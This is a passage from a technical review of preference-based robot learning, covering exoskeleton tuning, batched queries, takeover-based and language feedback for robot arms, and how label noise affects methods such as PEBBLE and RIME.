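Lighter exoskeletons add torque at the hips while the wearer does the walking. Their settings specify when in each step the push comes and how strong it is. *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri, 2025) fitted a linear reward to people's comparisons of settings on eWalk, a 5 kg device. *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a Gaussian process in a method called PbBO.

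| Method or device | People | Settings | Answers per session | Check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSpar (Atalante) | 3 | 1 | 20 trials | All 3 ranked three gaits as predicted |
| LineCoSpar (Atalante) | 6 | 6 | 30 trials | Predicted gait beat a random one in 20 of 24 comparisons |
| eWalk | 8 | 6 | 12 comparisons | 4 people did not consistently prefer the learned rise times to altered ones |
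| PbBO | 5 | 6 | 20 comparisons | Learned profile beat a random one in 90.7% of comparisons |

Ramella and colleagues' check was the most thorough because it changed the learned profile one kind of setting at a time. Most people preferred the original to versions with different peak torques or peak times. But four of the eight failed the check for rise time (how long the push takes to build up), even though the change covered 70% of the permitted range. For those four, the learned rise time was probably close to arbitrary. Twelve answers seem to have been enough to learn the settings that people could feel clearly.

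The linear reward also can't represent a preference for a push in the middle of the permitted range, only for an earlier or later one, so it tends to produce settings near the ends of each range. For all eight people, the backward push on the thigh ended up peaking near the earliest permitted moment. This preference may be real, since Ramella and colleagues point out that other studies also found early assistance helpful, but the model would have tended towards one end even for someone who liked the middle.

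PbBO speeds up the search by drawing 90% of its candidate settings from around those the wearer has liked and the rest from the whole range. It then picks two candidates that score high on estimated value plus a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks during the session. Participants chose the learned profile over a random one in 90.7% of comparisons. This corresponds to 136 out of 150, which is consistent with five checks in each of six sessions per person. The participants already knew the exoskeleton. They chose the learned profile less often when the random one resembled it.

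Liu and colleagues also measured effort in two or three of the participants. Walking on a treadmill took 9 to 13% less energy with the learned settings than without the exoskeleton. A good standard profile might achieve much of that saving. For two people, though, peak muscle activity was about 20% higher with random profiles than with the learned ones, so the choice of settings mattered.

A random setting is easy to beat. Comparing the learned setting with a sensible default would be a harder test and would show how much the personal tuning added. The participants were also all healthy, and Tucker and colleagues expect people with paraplegia, the intended users of devices like Atalante, to have different preferences.

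These answers also take much longer to give than answers about video clips. For each comparison on eWalk, a person walked for 20 seconds with one setting, 5 seconds without assistance and 20 seconds with the other setting, so twelve comparisons took at least nine minutes. At that pace, PEBBLE's smallest walking budget of 400 queries would take five hours, and its largest, 1,400, would take more than seventeen.

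### Reusing answers at other speeds

The best assistance changes with walking speed, so Liu and colleagues repeated the procedure at three speeds. In *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization*, Baek, Park and Kim (2026) try to avoid this repetition by treating the speed, or the weight a person is lifting, as another input to the Gaussian process. With the settings from their simulations, an answer at one speed strongly affects the estimate at a speed a quarter of the range away (a correlation of 0.88) and weakly affects it at the opposite end of the range (0.14).

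They tested the idea on recorded answers from nine healthy adults who had used ankle or elbow exoskeletons. They estimated each person's preferences from only five settings per condition and compared them with the estimates from that person's full data. For the ankle, sharing answers raised the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.72. Learning each speed separately would have taken about eight tries instead of five to do as well. For the elbow, sharing answers raised the correlation from 0.48 to 0.53, about the same gain as one extra try would give.

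Sharing gave worse estimates than separate learning in simulations where preferences changed abruptly between conditions. Baek and colleagues have not yet shown that sharing saves time in a live session, where the computer also has to choose what the person tries next.

### Asking questions in batches

The person has to wait while the computer finds the most informative question. In Bıyık and Sadigh's tests on five simulated tasks, each question took between 79 and 189 seconds to generate. Ten volunteers later taught the program their driving preferences, and its driving looked sensible after 70 questions. At 79 seconds each, generating those questions one at a time would have taken about an hour and a half.

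*Batch selection* chooses several questions at once, here ten, and updates the belief only after the person has answered them all. This cut the time per question to between 4 and 6 seconds, or about six minutes for 70 questions. Part of the saving came from having the batch methods choose from 500,000 pairs prepared in advance, while the one-at-a-time method designed each pair from scratch.

When the computer chooses ten questions at once, the tenth can't take account of the first nine answers. If it took the ten most informative questions, they might all be nearly the same, and the first answer would make the rest redundant. *Successive elimination* avoids this by starting from the 200 most informative questions. It finds the two most similar, drops the less informative one, and repeats until ten remain.

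Biyik and colleagues later found a rule that did better on four of five simulated tasks, including the Fetch arm. It uses a *determinantal point process*, which gives a high score to sets of questions that are both informative and different from one another. For two questions with informativeness $q_1$ and $q_2$ and similarity $S$ between 0 and 1, the score in its simplest form is

$$q_1^2 \, q_2^2 \, (1 - S^2)$$

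A pair of excellent but similar questions, with $q_1 = q_2 = 0.9$ and $S = 0.95$, scores 0.06. Replacing one with a weaker but less similar question, with $q_2 = 0.6$ and $S = 0.2$, raises the score to 0.28.

In theory, batches of ten could need ten times as many questions for the same guarantee. In that worst case, the computer learns nothing from nine questions in every batch, which these rules are designed to prevent. Still, when Bıyık and Sadigh tested the methods on a simple mathematical system, the computer learned more per answer from questions asked one at a time than from any of the batch methods.

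The volunteers answered 70 questions, far more than the ideal of ten halvings, even though the driving task had only four weights to learn. A second task with four features, tossing an object into a basket, took about 100 questions. Both tasks were simulated, as was the Fetch arm, so this work shows how to choose questions efficiently but provides no hardware result for robot arms.

### What a short list of features leaves out

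All of these methods need someone to choose the features or settings in advance, and no number of answers can teach the machine a preference that those features or settings don't cover. A wearer of Atalante who dislikes how hard the foot lands can express that only as far as step length or pelvis angle affects the landing. The Fetch arm's features contain only distances, so a person can't teach it to hold a cup upright.

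A missing feature can also distort the weights of the others. For example, the person may want the cup held upright when the reward model has no feature for the cup's angle. If the arm happens to hold the cup upright mostly when it moves high above the table, the person's answers will wrongly increase the weight on height, and further answers of the same kind will make the model more certain of that weight.

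Researchers who favour neural reward models can object that choosing features by hand brings back the engineering that preferences should make unnecessary. Anyone who can list what makes a good backflip is partway to writing a reward function, and camera images have no obvious short list of features. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and hope to learn the features from preferences too. That would presumably require more answers from people, and Bıyık and Sadigh had remarked earlier that deep reinforcement learning can increase the number of queries.

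The objection is strong for new skills but weaker for adjusting a machine that already works. Atalante's engineers had computed stable gaits before collecting any preferences, and the hip exoskeletons applied only torques within limits set for comfort or safety. Wearers therefore didn't have to teach the machine to walk, and they tried only options the engineers considered acceptable. The quadruped that learned a "happy" walk from a few answers had the same advantage. The drone had no working controller for the powerloop, so its trainers needed a general reward model and 1,000 labels.

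## Richer feedback on real robot arms

A robot arm learning a new task usually needs far more answers from people than an exoskeleton with ready-made gaits. Several recent projects therefore try to learn more from each piece of feedback. They ask several questions about the same pair of videos, learn from the moments when a person takes control of the arm, or let people say how a motion should change.

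### Several questions about one pair of videos

Suppose a robot arm has to move a slice of toast from a tray to a plate. In one video it places the toast neatly but grips it with its fingers. In another it uses a spatula, as it should, but drops the toast. People asked which attempt is better overall will answer inconsistently, because neither is clearly better. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) introduce FPL, a method in which annotators judge one quality, or *axis*, at a time, such as speed, hygiene or neatness. They watch two complete attempts side by side and, for each axis, pick the better one or call a tie. Ties are left out of training.

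All the answers train a single reward model, which takes the name of the axis as an extra input. With $\ell$ for the name, the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

$$P(A \succ B \mid \ell) = \frac{e^{R(A,\ell)}}{e^{R(A,\ell)} + e^{R(B,\ell)}}$$

If the attempt with the fingers scores 1 point higher than the other on neatness and 2 points lower on hygiene, it has a 73% chance of being preferred for neatness and a 12% chance of being preferred for hygiene. A model with one overall score gives only one probability for the pair, and conflicting answers push it towards 50%.

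The reward model builds on Qwen, a network already trained on images and text, so it can treat "fast" and "speed" as similar from the start. The axes play the same role as the hand-chosen features in linear reward models, but nobody has to write a formula for qualities such as hygiene.

On the physical arm, the feedback was "freeform" only for the toast task, where annotators wrote their own axes and used 41 different labels for what amounted to six topics. For the other three tasks, the researchers chose the axes in advance.

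### Training the arm on requested scores

The policy starts from π0.5, a *vision-language-action model*, which is a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. FPL trains it as follows:

1. The reward model scores every stored attempt on every axis.
2. The computer rescales the scores so that 0 is the average attempt and 1 is one standard deviation above it.
3. It adds these numbers to the written instruction, for example "speed: 0.5" and "hygiene: −2.1".
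4. The policy learns to reproduce the movements in each attempt, given that attempt's instruction.
5. When the robot is working, the operator writes in high numbers, and the policy produces the kind of movement that went with high scores.

The robot then makes new attempts, people compare them, and the process repeats. The policy learns by imitation throughout, and it can use bad attempts as well as good ones because the numbers distinguish the two.

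In a simulated test, the policy also combined qualities that never occurred together in the initial data. The demonstrations included fast and slow placements of a nut on the left peg, but only slow ones on the right. When high scores were requested for both speed and the right peg, the arm placed the nut there in an average of 253 steps, compared with 348 for a policy that imitated the demonstrations.

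### Results on the Franka arm

The physical tests used a Franka arm with two cameras. Each answer count below is the number of pairs times the number of axes, except for the toast test, where Torne and colleagues report the count directly.

| Task | Demonstrations | Robot attempts | Pairs compared | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the table | 100 | 270 | 325 | 1,625 |
| Plate toast | 148 | 128 | 295 | 1,477 |
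| Fold shorts | 138 | 130 | 239 | 2,390 |
| Put a cube in the requested bowl | 0 | 400 | 250 | 750 |

People gave all of these answers. Torne and colleagues compared FPL with imitation and with two versions in which people said only which attempt was better overall. One version used as many pairs as FPL, and the other used many more so that it had about as many answers as FPL, except on the shorts, where it had 1,336. The table shows success rates from about 20 attempts per method.

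| Training method | Table | Toast | Shorts | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the demonstrations | 68% | 15% | 10% | 33% |
| Imitation, with successful robot attempts added | 65% | 30% | 25% | 29% |
| Overall preference, same number of pairs | 64% | 0% | 25% | 43% |
| Overall preference, more pairs | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% |
| FPL | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% |

FPL's average of 75% is 38 percentage points above the next best method. The cube task inflates this lead a little because it tests whether an operator can direct the arm to one of three bowls. The other methods have no way to do this, so they score about as well as guessing. Over the remaining three tasks, the lead is 33 points. The table-setting scores also seem to include partial credit, because they vary much less than the results of 20 pass-or-fail attempts would.

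Asking several questions about one pair saves viewing time. Torne and colleagues found that people gave each answer about 1.85 times as fast as an overall preference. Answering five questions about a pair therefore takes about 2.7 times as long as giving one overall preference, and the 295 toast pairs took roughly as much time as 800 overall preferences. The larger baseline used 1,492 overall preferences, which took nearly twice as long to collect, but the arm succeeded in 2 of 20 attempts, compared with 14 for FPL. On the shorts, the labelling times were about equal. FPL succeeded 11 times and the baseline 6 times, a difference that could still be due to chance.

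It's less clear how much of the improvement comes from FPL's extra questions and how much from the way it trains the policy. On a simulated task of putting two objects away in order, the training method mattered far more. FPL succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 79% for a policy trained the same way from the same number of answers about overall preference. When the researchers kept FPL's reward model but averaged its axes into one score and trained the policy by a more conventional method, success fell to 18%.

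### A takeover as a preference

The next group of methods trains the arm by reinforcement learning on the physical robot while a person watches. When the arm is about to make a mistake, the person takes over with a *3D mouse*, a knob that moves the gripper in any direction, and hands control back once the danger has passed. An earlier system, HIL-SERL, stores the person's movements as extra experience for the learning algorithm.

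Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, point out that a takeover also reveals a preference, because the person chooses their own action over the one the policy proposed. OHP-RL stores both actions and pulls the policy towards the person's action and away from the rejected one. Ordinary reinforcement learning continues at the same time, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise.

The person's correction may stop being useful as the policy improves, or may be clumsy to begin with. OHP-RL therefore learns a *gate*, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the preference pulls in each situation. In situations where the person took over, training moves the gate towards

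$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(Q(\text{person}) - Q(\text{policy}))}}$$

where $Q$ is the critic's estimate of future reward for each action. In ordinary situations, training moves the gate towards 0. Suppose the critic values the person's action at 0.7 and the policy's at 0.3. The target is then 0.60. If practice raises the policy's action to 0.9, the target falls to 0.45. The change is small because the total reward is never more than 1. Leaving aside the algorithm's bonus for random actions, the target can only range from 0.27 to 0.73, so it never shuts out the person's correction completely.

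Mo and colleagues tested the method on three tasks with a Franka arm. The arm had to press a bell from above without tipping it over, push a ball to a goal, and move a sandbag that changed shape in its grip. The table shows how often each trained policy succeeded without help.

| Method | Use of takeovers | Bell | Ball | Sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Imitates the person, with no task reward | 64% | 26% | 12% |
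| HACO | Trains the critic, with no task reward | 0% | 6% | 4% |
| PVP (modified) | Trains the critic alongside the task reward | 100% | 32% | 34% |
| HIL-SERL | Adds them to the stored experience | 98% | 36% | 16% |
| SILRI | Imitates the person alongside the task reward | 100% | 46% | 66% |
| OHP-RL | Treats them as gated preferences | 100% | 70% | 68% |

OHP-RL clearly leads only on the ball. The percentages are consistent with 50 attempts per method, and if that is the number, OHP-RL leads SILRI on the sandbag by one attempt.

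On the bell task, success fell to 76% when the preference had a fixed strength of 0.5 everywhere. Success returned to 100% with a gate that moved towards 0.5 after takeovers and towards 0 elsewhere, though each press took 3.0 seconds instead of 2.4. So most of the benefit seems to come from limiting the preference to the right situations, and comparing the two actions' values makes presses somewhat faster.

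OHP-RL can still learn when the person's corrections aren't very skilful. In one test on the sandbag, the person moved the arm away from danger but not back onto a good path. SILRI's success rate dropped from 66% to 30% because it imitates whatever the person does, while OHP-RL's dropped from 68% to 52%.

Mo and colleagues report that takeovers became less frequent during training, and that OHP-RL needed fewer than the other methods on the bell task. They plot the rate over time but give no totals, so the total human effort used to train each policy is unknown.

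### What went wrong before the takeover

A person usually takes over after the arm has been doing badly for a while. If the attempt then succeeds, the learning algorithm credits every earlier step, including the bad ones, so the policy can learn to repeat the mistake that made the person take over.

*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this with a method called PACT. A small network, trained on 20 demonstrations, estimates progress from camera images on a scale from 0 to 1. If estimated progress drops by more than 0.045 within four steps before a takeover, PACT marks the stretch as a mistake. If the critic also wrongly rates the policy's action above the person's at the moment of takeover, PACT lowers the critic's targets along the marked stretch. It subtracts the full difference between the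 two ratings at the last step and less at earlier steps, which may have been harmless. For example, if the critic rates the policy's action 0.6 and the person's 0.5, the target falls by 0.1 at the last marked step but only 0.005 at the first.

PACT also pulls the policy towards the person's action, as OHP-RL does. When fitting a block into a hole, the arm reached 90% success in 30 minutes with both the pull and the correction to the critic, 80% without the pull and 60% without the correction.

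Liu and colleagues report how long training ran and what share of the robot's steps the person controlled. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate of how many minutes the person spent steering.

| Task | Success: HIL-SERL | Success: PACT | Minutes steering: HIL-SERL | Minutes steering: PACT | Total minutes: PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a toaster handle | 85% | 95% | 10 | 4 | 21 |
| Insert a block | 73% | 90% | 23 | 10 | 30 |
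| Pick up a toy banana | 67% | 95% | 27 | 12 | 47 |
| Move an eggplant to a plate | 55% | 70% | 61 | 35 | 95 |
| Move a part between pegs | 10% | 62.5% | 80 | 58 | 122 |

All of this took place on a physical Galaxea A1X arm. PACT cut the average steering time from about 40 minutes to 24 and the average total from 81 minutes to 63. Steering time fell partly because PACT's policies were better, and a person has less to correct when the arm performs well.

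PACT infers from the images when the mistake began. Zhu and colleagues instead ask the person to rate how late they took over, from 1 (the robot had made a minor mistake) to 4 (it had already crashed, or the person couldn't prevent a failure). The person can give this rating afterwards. The computer turns the ratings into preferences between stretches of behaviour. A stretch that led to a takeover counts as worse than one that didn't, provided the person was at least as tolerant of errors during the stretch that led to the takeover. Without that condition, a stretch could look better only because the person wasn't paying attention.

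Late takeovers make worse training data than early ones because they show how to escape a crash but not how to stay out of danger. In a simulated humanoid test with a scripted expert and equal amounts of data, a policy that imitated early takeovers scored 4,165, while one that imitated late takeovers scored 3,343.

Zhu and colleagues tested their remedy with people in a driving simulator. On a highway, after about 2,200 takeovers, the car crashed or left the road in 34% of attempts, compared with 85% when it simply imitated the takeovers. The rate was 58% when the method used rough delay levels instead of the person's own. The improvement was smaller at a roundabout (24% against 36%) and at an intersection (40% against 45%). They haven't tried the method on a robot arm, where mistakes may be harder to see than a car drifting out of its lane.

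### Saying how the motion should change

Most people can't steer a robot arm well, but they can say "move farther from the stove". *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the University of Southern California that learns from such remarks. The person watches one motion instead of two and types how it should change.

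The system turns each motion into a list of numbers $\phi$ and each sentence into a list $\psi$ of the same length. It first trains on pairs of motions with a sentence that describes how the second differs from the first, until $\psi$ points in roughly the same direction as the difference between the two motions. Adding a sentence to a motion then gives an imaginary improved motion:

$$\phi_{\text{improved}} = \phi + \psi$$

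In a simplified version with only two numbers, for speed and distance from the stove, adding the sentence "move farther from the stove" at (0, 1) to a motion at (0.3, 0.2) would give an imaginary motion at (0.3, 1.2). The reward model learns that this imaginary motion is better than the one the person saw. It also learns that it is better than the motions other sentences would have produced, on the assumption that the person mentioned the most important problem first. These extra comparisons are why a sentence carries more information than a choice between two clips.

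In the user study, a WidowX arm had to take a spoon from a hook above a stove without hitting a pan. Ten people each gave 20 typed remarks and 20 pairwise choices, and half started with the remarks. After every five answers, they rated the motion that the reward model currently ranked highest. Ratings over the session were significantly higher with typed remarks than with pairwise choices.

Each typed remark took 11.3% less time than a comparison. People watched half as many motions, but writing a sentence took up most of the time this saved. In *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, Bıyık describes the approach as "almost 2×" faster than comparisons in wall-clock time. The time saved per answer is too small to account for that figure alone, so people would also have to reach the same result with a little over half as many answers.

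Nine of the ten participants were satisfied with the time language feedback took, but only one was satisfied with the time for comparisons. However, eight found comparisons convenient and six found language convenient, so some people evidently prefer clicking to writing.

The study was a fairly easy test. The reward model only had to choose among 32 recorded motions, and five ideal yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one of them. The arm didn't learn a new policy. The participants also rated their experience with machine learning at 4.1 out of 5 on average. Before the study, the system needed 321 recorded motions and 496 sentences, which software paired using hand-written measures of speed, distance from the pan and success with the spoon. The system can't be expected to understand remarks about objects outside that data. Hirota and colleagues leave vaguer remarks, such as "be careful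 around that stove", to future work.

### Why a takeover isn't one query

A comparison always has two clips and one answer, but a takeover can last one step or a hundred. If a person steers the arm for 40 steps, OHP-RL stores 40 preferences, whereas PACT stores only one, from the first step. The same takeover would therefore count as 40 queries in OHP-RL and one in PACT.

At each step, the person also supplies more than a choice, because the robot can directly copy their complete movement in up to six directions. A person who watches without touching the controls also gives feedback, since not intervening suggests that nothing has gone badly wrong. The driving experiments show that counting pieces of feedback can be misleading. On the highway, Zhu and colleagues added about as many pairwise comparisons as there were takeovers to the takeover data, and the crash rate was 83%, almost the same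 as without them. Their own method reduced it to 34% without extra comparisons, but each takeover had also required steering and a judgement about delay.

More informative feedback usually takes more effort to give. Bıyık notes that easy forms of feedback tend to provide little information each, so the robot may need many more of them. Each takeover provides more information, but it requires someone who can handle the controls and who watches the robot throughout training, whereas several people can label videos at home a week later. Typed remarks require neither skill with the controls nor constant attention, but the system has to interpret them and can get their meaning wrong.

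### Human minutes for a working policy

The fairest common measure would be the human time needed for a policy to reach a stated success rate, including demonstrations, supervision and resets. None of these papers reports it in full, though PACT comes closest. Its three policies with at least 90% success took 21, 30 and 47 minutes of supervised training, plus the time to record 20 demonstrations for each. These training times are in the same range as the 35 minutes to an hour that 700 short comparisons took in the 2017 experiments, but they include all the robot's practice, and the policies worked on a physical arm.

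The other results allow only partial estimates of human time. Mo and colleagues report success rates but not human time, and Hirota and colleagues compare time per answer but don't train a policy. FPL's labelling time could easily be calculated from the number of answers and the average time for each. But for setting the table, the total would also include recording 100 demonstrations and putting the plates, cup and cutlery back before each of the robot's 270 attempts.

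## When the person answering makes mistakes: B-Pref and RIME

Measuring feedback by the number of answers, or by the minutes spent giving them, assumes that every answer is correct. Most of the experiments behind the low query counts used scripted teachers that, unlike people, never make mistakes. A wrong answer does more harm when a method learns more from each answer.

### Five imperfect teachers

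Lee and colleagues built B-Pref partly to measure this. Besides the error-free scripted teacher, the benchmark has five others with one fault each. They all start from the Bradley-Terry formula with two extra settings, $\beta$ and $\gamma$:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r(A_t)}}{e^{\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r(A_t)} + e^{\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r(B_t)}}$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps in a clip and $r(A_t)$ is the ground-truth reward at step $t$ of clip $A$. The number $\beta$ sets how reliably the teacher picks the higher-scoring clip, and $\gamma$ sets how much the early steps count. With $\gamma = 1$ and an infinitely large $\beta$, the teacher never errs. The five faults are:

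- *Guessing on close pairs* ($\beta = 1$). The teacher picks a clip that is 1 point better 73% of the time and a clip that is 5 points better 99% of the time.
- *Short memory* ($\gamma = 0.9$). The last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry 65% of the weight, so a stumble at the start hardly matters.
- *Skipping.* The teacher refuses to answer if both clips score below a threshold.
- *Ties.* The teacher calls a tie if the two totals differ by less than a threshold.
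- *Mistakes* ($\epsilon = 0.1$). The teacher gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however obvious the right one is.

Both thresholds are a tenth of the current policy's average reward per clip. A walker that scores 800 over 1,000 steps averages 40 points per 50-step clip, so the teacher calls a tie if two clips differ by less than 4 points. Early in training, when the walker scores only 100, the teacher can distinguish clips that differ by only half a point, although people find it hardest to choose at that stage.

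The first fault also depends on the scale of the task's rewards. If a benchmark's designers multiplied every reward by ten, the 73% would become 99.995%, and the same teacher would almost never err.

### How far PEBBLE fell

Lee and colleagues ran PEBBLE and Preference PPO ten times with each teacher on two walking tasks and two arm tasks. Both methods learned fairly well when the teacher called ties or skipped queries. Both often did poorly when it gave wrong answers, either by guessing on close pairs or by making mistakes. Lee and colleagues show the size of these drops only in graphs, but Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, later ran PEBBLE with most of the same teachers and give average results over five runs:

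| Scripted teacher | Walker, 500 labels | Quadruped, 2,000 | Button Press, 10,000 | Hammer, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-free | 877 | 620 | 100% | 37% |
| Ties | 931 | 743 | 100% | 53% |
| Skipping | 904 | 776 | 100% | 55% |
| Short memory | 763 | 623 | 99.8% | 48% |
| 10% mistakes | 749 | 292 | 93% | 37% |

On the quadruped, a 10% error rate cut the score by more than half. Ties and skipped queries helped on both walking tasks, perhaps because an error-free teacher picks a winner even when two clips are almost equal, and the reward model then learns a difference that hardly exists. The Hammer results vary too much between runs to rank the teachers. Cheng and colleagues didn't test the teacher that guesses on close pairs, but in the residual reward experiments PEBBLE reached only about 72% on Button Press with that teacher.

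Mistakes on obvious pairs do so much damage because the cross-entropy loss has its largest gradients on unexpected answers. If the reward model gives the better clip a 95% chance of being preferred, the gradient from one mistake is as large as the combined gradient from 19 correct answers. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which should reduce the damage, but Lee and colleagues found that the assumption made little difference on the walker.

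### What random errors cost

Suppose each answer counts as +1 for clip $A$ and −1 for clip $B$, and error-free answers to some question would average $m$. If each answer flips independently with probability $e$, the average shrinks to $(1-2e)m$. The random scatter in an average of $n$ answers stays at roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$. For the weaker signal to stand out as clearly as before, the scatter has to shrink by the same factor, which takes

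$$\frac{1}{(1-2e)^2}$$

times as many labels.

For example, suppose error-free answers would favour high steps over low ones 60 to 40. With a 25% error rate, the split becomes 55 to 45. The lead is half as large, so it takes four times as many answers to detect. At a 10% error rate the factor is 1.6, and at 40% it is 25. The 700 queries of the 2017 experiments would become about 1,100 at 10%, 2,800 at 25% and 17,500 at 40%. (The earlier calculations in bits give slightly higher costs, because they start from questions whose answers would be perfectly informative.)

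This arithmetic holds only if there are enough labels for errors to average out, which a small budget may not provide. If only three labels compare kneeling with lying down, and each has a 25% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong 16% of the time. With 25 labels, it is wrong 0.3% of the time. The reward model also rarely gets two labels for the same pair, so it can average errors only across similar pairs. A network with tens of thousands of weights can instead fit a wrong label exactly, especially when it has few others to fit.

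### Errors that more labels can't cure

Averaging answers removes errors only if the errors cancel out. Suppose an arm brushes the table in clip A and avoids it in clip B, but the camera angle hides the contact and A is faster. If 70% of people choose A, 1,000 answers will give a precise estimate of that preference, and more labels will make the reward model more confident in the wrong ranking.

Beliefs about the robot can have a similar effect. A human study in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found that what people believe about an agent's abilities significantly changes which behaviour they prefer. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, includes preference-based reinforcement learning.) For example, someone may forgive a stumble if they expect the robot to recover, but not if they expect it to fall. Simple interventions changed these beliefs,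 so better instructions may help more here than extra queries.

### How RIME sorts the labels

RIME, a method by Cheng and colleagues, extends PEBBLE with a filter for suspect labels. It relies on the observation, from other uses of neural networks, that they tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors. A label that the reward model still predicts badly is therefore more likely to be wrong.

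If $p$ is the probability that the reward model gives to the clip the person chose, the label's loss is $-\ln p$. At every training step, RIME sorts the labels by this number:

1. It trains on labels whose loss is below a lower threshold.
2. It ignores labels above that threshold, though they can return later if the model changes.
3. It reverses labels whose loss is above 6.9, which means that the model gave the person's choice less than a 0.1% chance, and trains on the reversed version.

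The lower threshold is

$$\tau = -\ln \rho + \frac{\rho}{2} + c_t\, s$$

where $\rho$ is the largest loss among the labels used in the previous update. Suppose $\rho = 0.3$, so that the model gave at least a 74% chance to the chosen clip in every trusted label. If someone reversed one of those labels, the clip it now favoured would have at most a 26% chance, for a loss of at least 1.35. The first two terms add up to that number.

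The last term raises the threshold because correct labels about new behaviour also start with a high loss. In this term, $s$ is the standard deviation of the losses and $c_t$ falls from 3 to 1 during training. With $s = 0.5$, the threshold in the example starts at 2.85 and falls to 1.85. The filter therefore rejects choices that the model gives less than a 6% chance at first, and less than a 16% chance later.

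This kind of filter needs a sensible reward model from the start, or it will discard correct labels. In PEBBLE, the reward model is random when the first labels arrive, and the policy learned during exploration gets worse before it improves. RIME gives the reward model a *warm start* by training it during exploration to predict the reward for reaching unfamiliar states, rescaled to between −1 and 1. The reward model learns nothing about the task this way, but it is consistent with the policy and the critic when the questions begin, so the robot loses less of what it has learned.

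### Results at stated error rates

Cheng and colleagues tested RIME with the scripted teacher that makes mistakes. The table gives average results over five runs when the number of labels stays the same and the error rate rises:

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE, 10% | PEBBLE, 20% | PEBBLE, 30% | RIME, 10% | RIME, 20% | RIME, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 500 | 749 | 490 | 230 | 909 | 806 | 493 |
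| Quadruped | 2,000 | 292 | 171 | 125 | 484 | 400 | 117 |
| Button Press | 10,000 | 93% | 22% | 18% | 99.9% | 92% | 39% |
| Hammer | 20,000 | 37% | 20% | 16% | 47% | 41% | 2% |

RIME helps a great deal at a 20% error rate. At 30% it still helps on two tasks, but it does no better than PEBBLE on the quadruped and worse on Hammer. Doubling the number of labels at 30% raised RIME's score from 493 to 741 on the walker and from 39% to 80% on Button Press. PEBBLE's score on Button Press rose only from 18% to 22%.

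When labels are scarce, the warm start and the filter help much more together than separately. On the walker, with 1,000 labels and 30% errors, PEBBLE scored 431. Adding only the warm start raised the score to 483, adding only the filter raised it to 457, and adding both raised it to 741.

At higher error rates, extra labels helped much less than the formula predicts. With 40% of labels wrong, RIME scored 498 on the walker with 1,000 labels and 555 with 10,000. By the formula, those 10,000 labels are equivalent to 400 error-free ones and should be more useful than 500 labels with 10% errors. Yet RIME scored 909 with those 500. One likely reason is that RIME judges the labels with a model trained on the same labels, so its mistakes can reinforce themselves.

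Methods designed to need fewer answers performed worst when some answers were wrong. Averaged over five error rates, PEBBLE scored 692 on the walker, RUNE 584, MRN 537 and SURF 211. PEBBLE also beat all three on the other five tasks. SURF's large drop makes sense, since its pseudo-labels spread the reward model's errors to unjudged pairs. These results are the most direct evidence that reducing the need for feedback makes methods less reliable, because every method received the same number of labels with the same share of errors.

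### Five students and a backflip

Cheng and colleagues also compared RIME with PEBBLE using five students in unrelated fields who knew nothing about robotics. Their only instruction was that the simulated one-legged hopper should do backflips. Each student trained one policy with each method, giving 100 labels per policy in rounds of ten. The software shuffled the two methods' clips together so the students couldn't tell which method they were labeling for.

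RIME learned consecutive backflips and did significantly better than PEBBLE. Labelling took about 5 minutes, or 20 minutes including the waits for training. The 5 minutes work out to about 3 seconds per answer if they cover one method's labels, or about 1.5 seconds if they cover both methods' labels.

Nearly 40% of the students' answers disagreed with a reward function that experts had written for the backflip. If those disagreements had been random errors, 100 labels would have been about as useful as four error-free ones, which seems far too few to teach a backflip. So a large part of the disagreement was probably consistent, as with the drone, whose annotator contradicted the hand-written reward about as often. The result also doesn't fit the 75% accuracy threshold from the few-shot experiments.

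It is therefore unclear why RIME did better. The filter may have removed careless answers, or the warm start may have produced most of the improvement, as it can when there are few labels. Cheng and colleagues didn't test the two parts separately with people.

### When a correct answer looks like a mistake

The filter treats a correct label as a mistake if the reward model gives it a low enough probability. Suppose a person wants an arm to move quickly except near a glass. Most of the early labels favour speed. When the person prefers a slow clip near the glass, the reward model may score that clip 4 points lower than the faster one, which gives it a 2% chance of being preferred. With the thresholds in the earlier example, RIME ignores the label. If the model scores the clip 7 points lower, RIME reverses the label and trains the reward model to favour moving quickly near the glass.

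At that point the reward model's confidence meets SURF's stricter threshold for a pseudo-label. A reversed label is in effect a pseudo-label that overrides the person's answer. The scripted tests can't reveal this problem, because in them every answer that contradicts the ground-truth reward is a mistake.

Reversing labels is also the part of RIME that could most easily be dropped. Without it, the walker's score with 30% errors fell from 741 to 693, though success on Button Press fell from 80% to 51%. Asking the person about a suspect pair again would be safer, and would take one more query per suspect label. At a 10% error rate, a person would repeat a random mistake only one time in ten, but should usually repeat a real preference.

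*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) builds a single representation of all the preferred clips and rewards behaviour that resembles it, rather than judging individual labels. One wrong label therefore has little influence, and the method's results stay consistent as label noise rises. A rare but correct preference would presumably have little influence too.

### What labellers overlook

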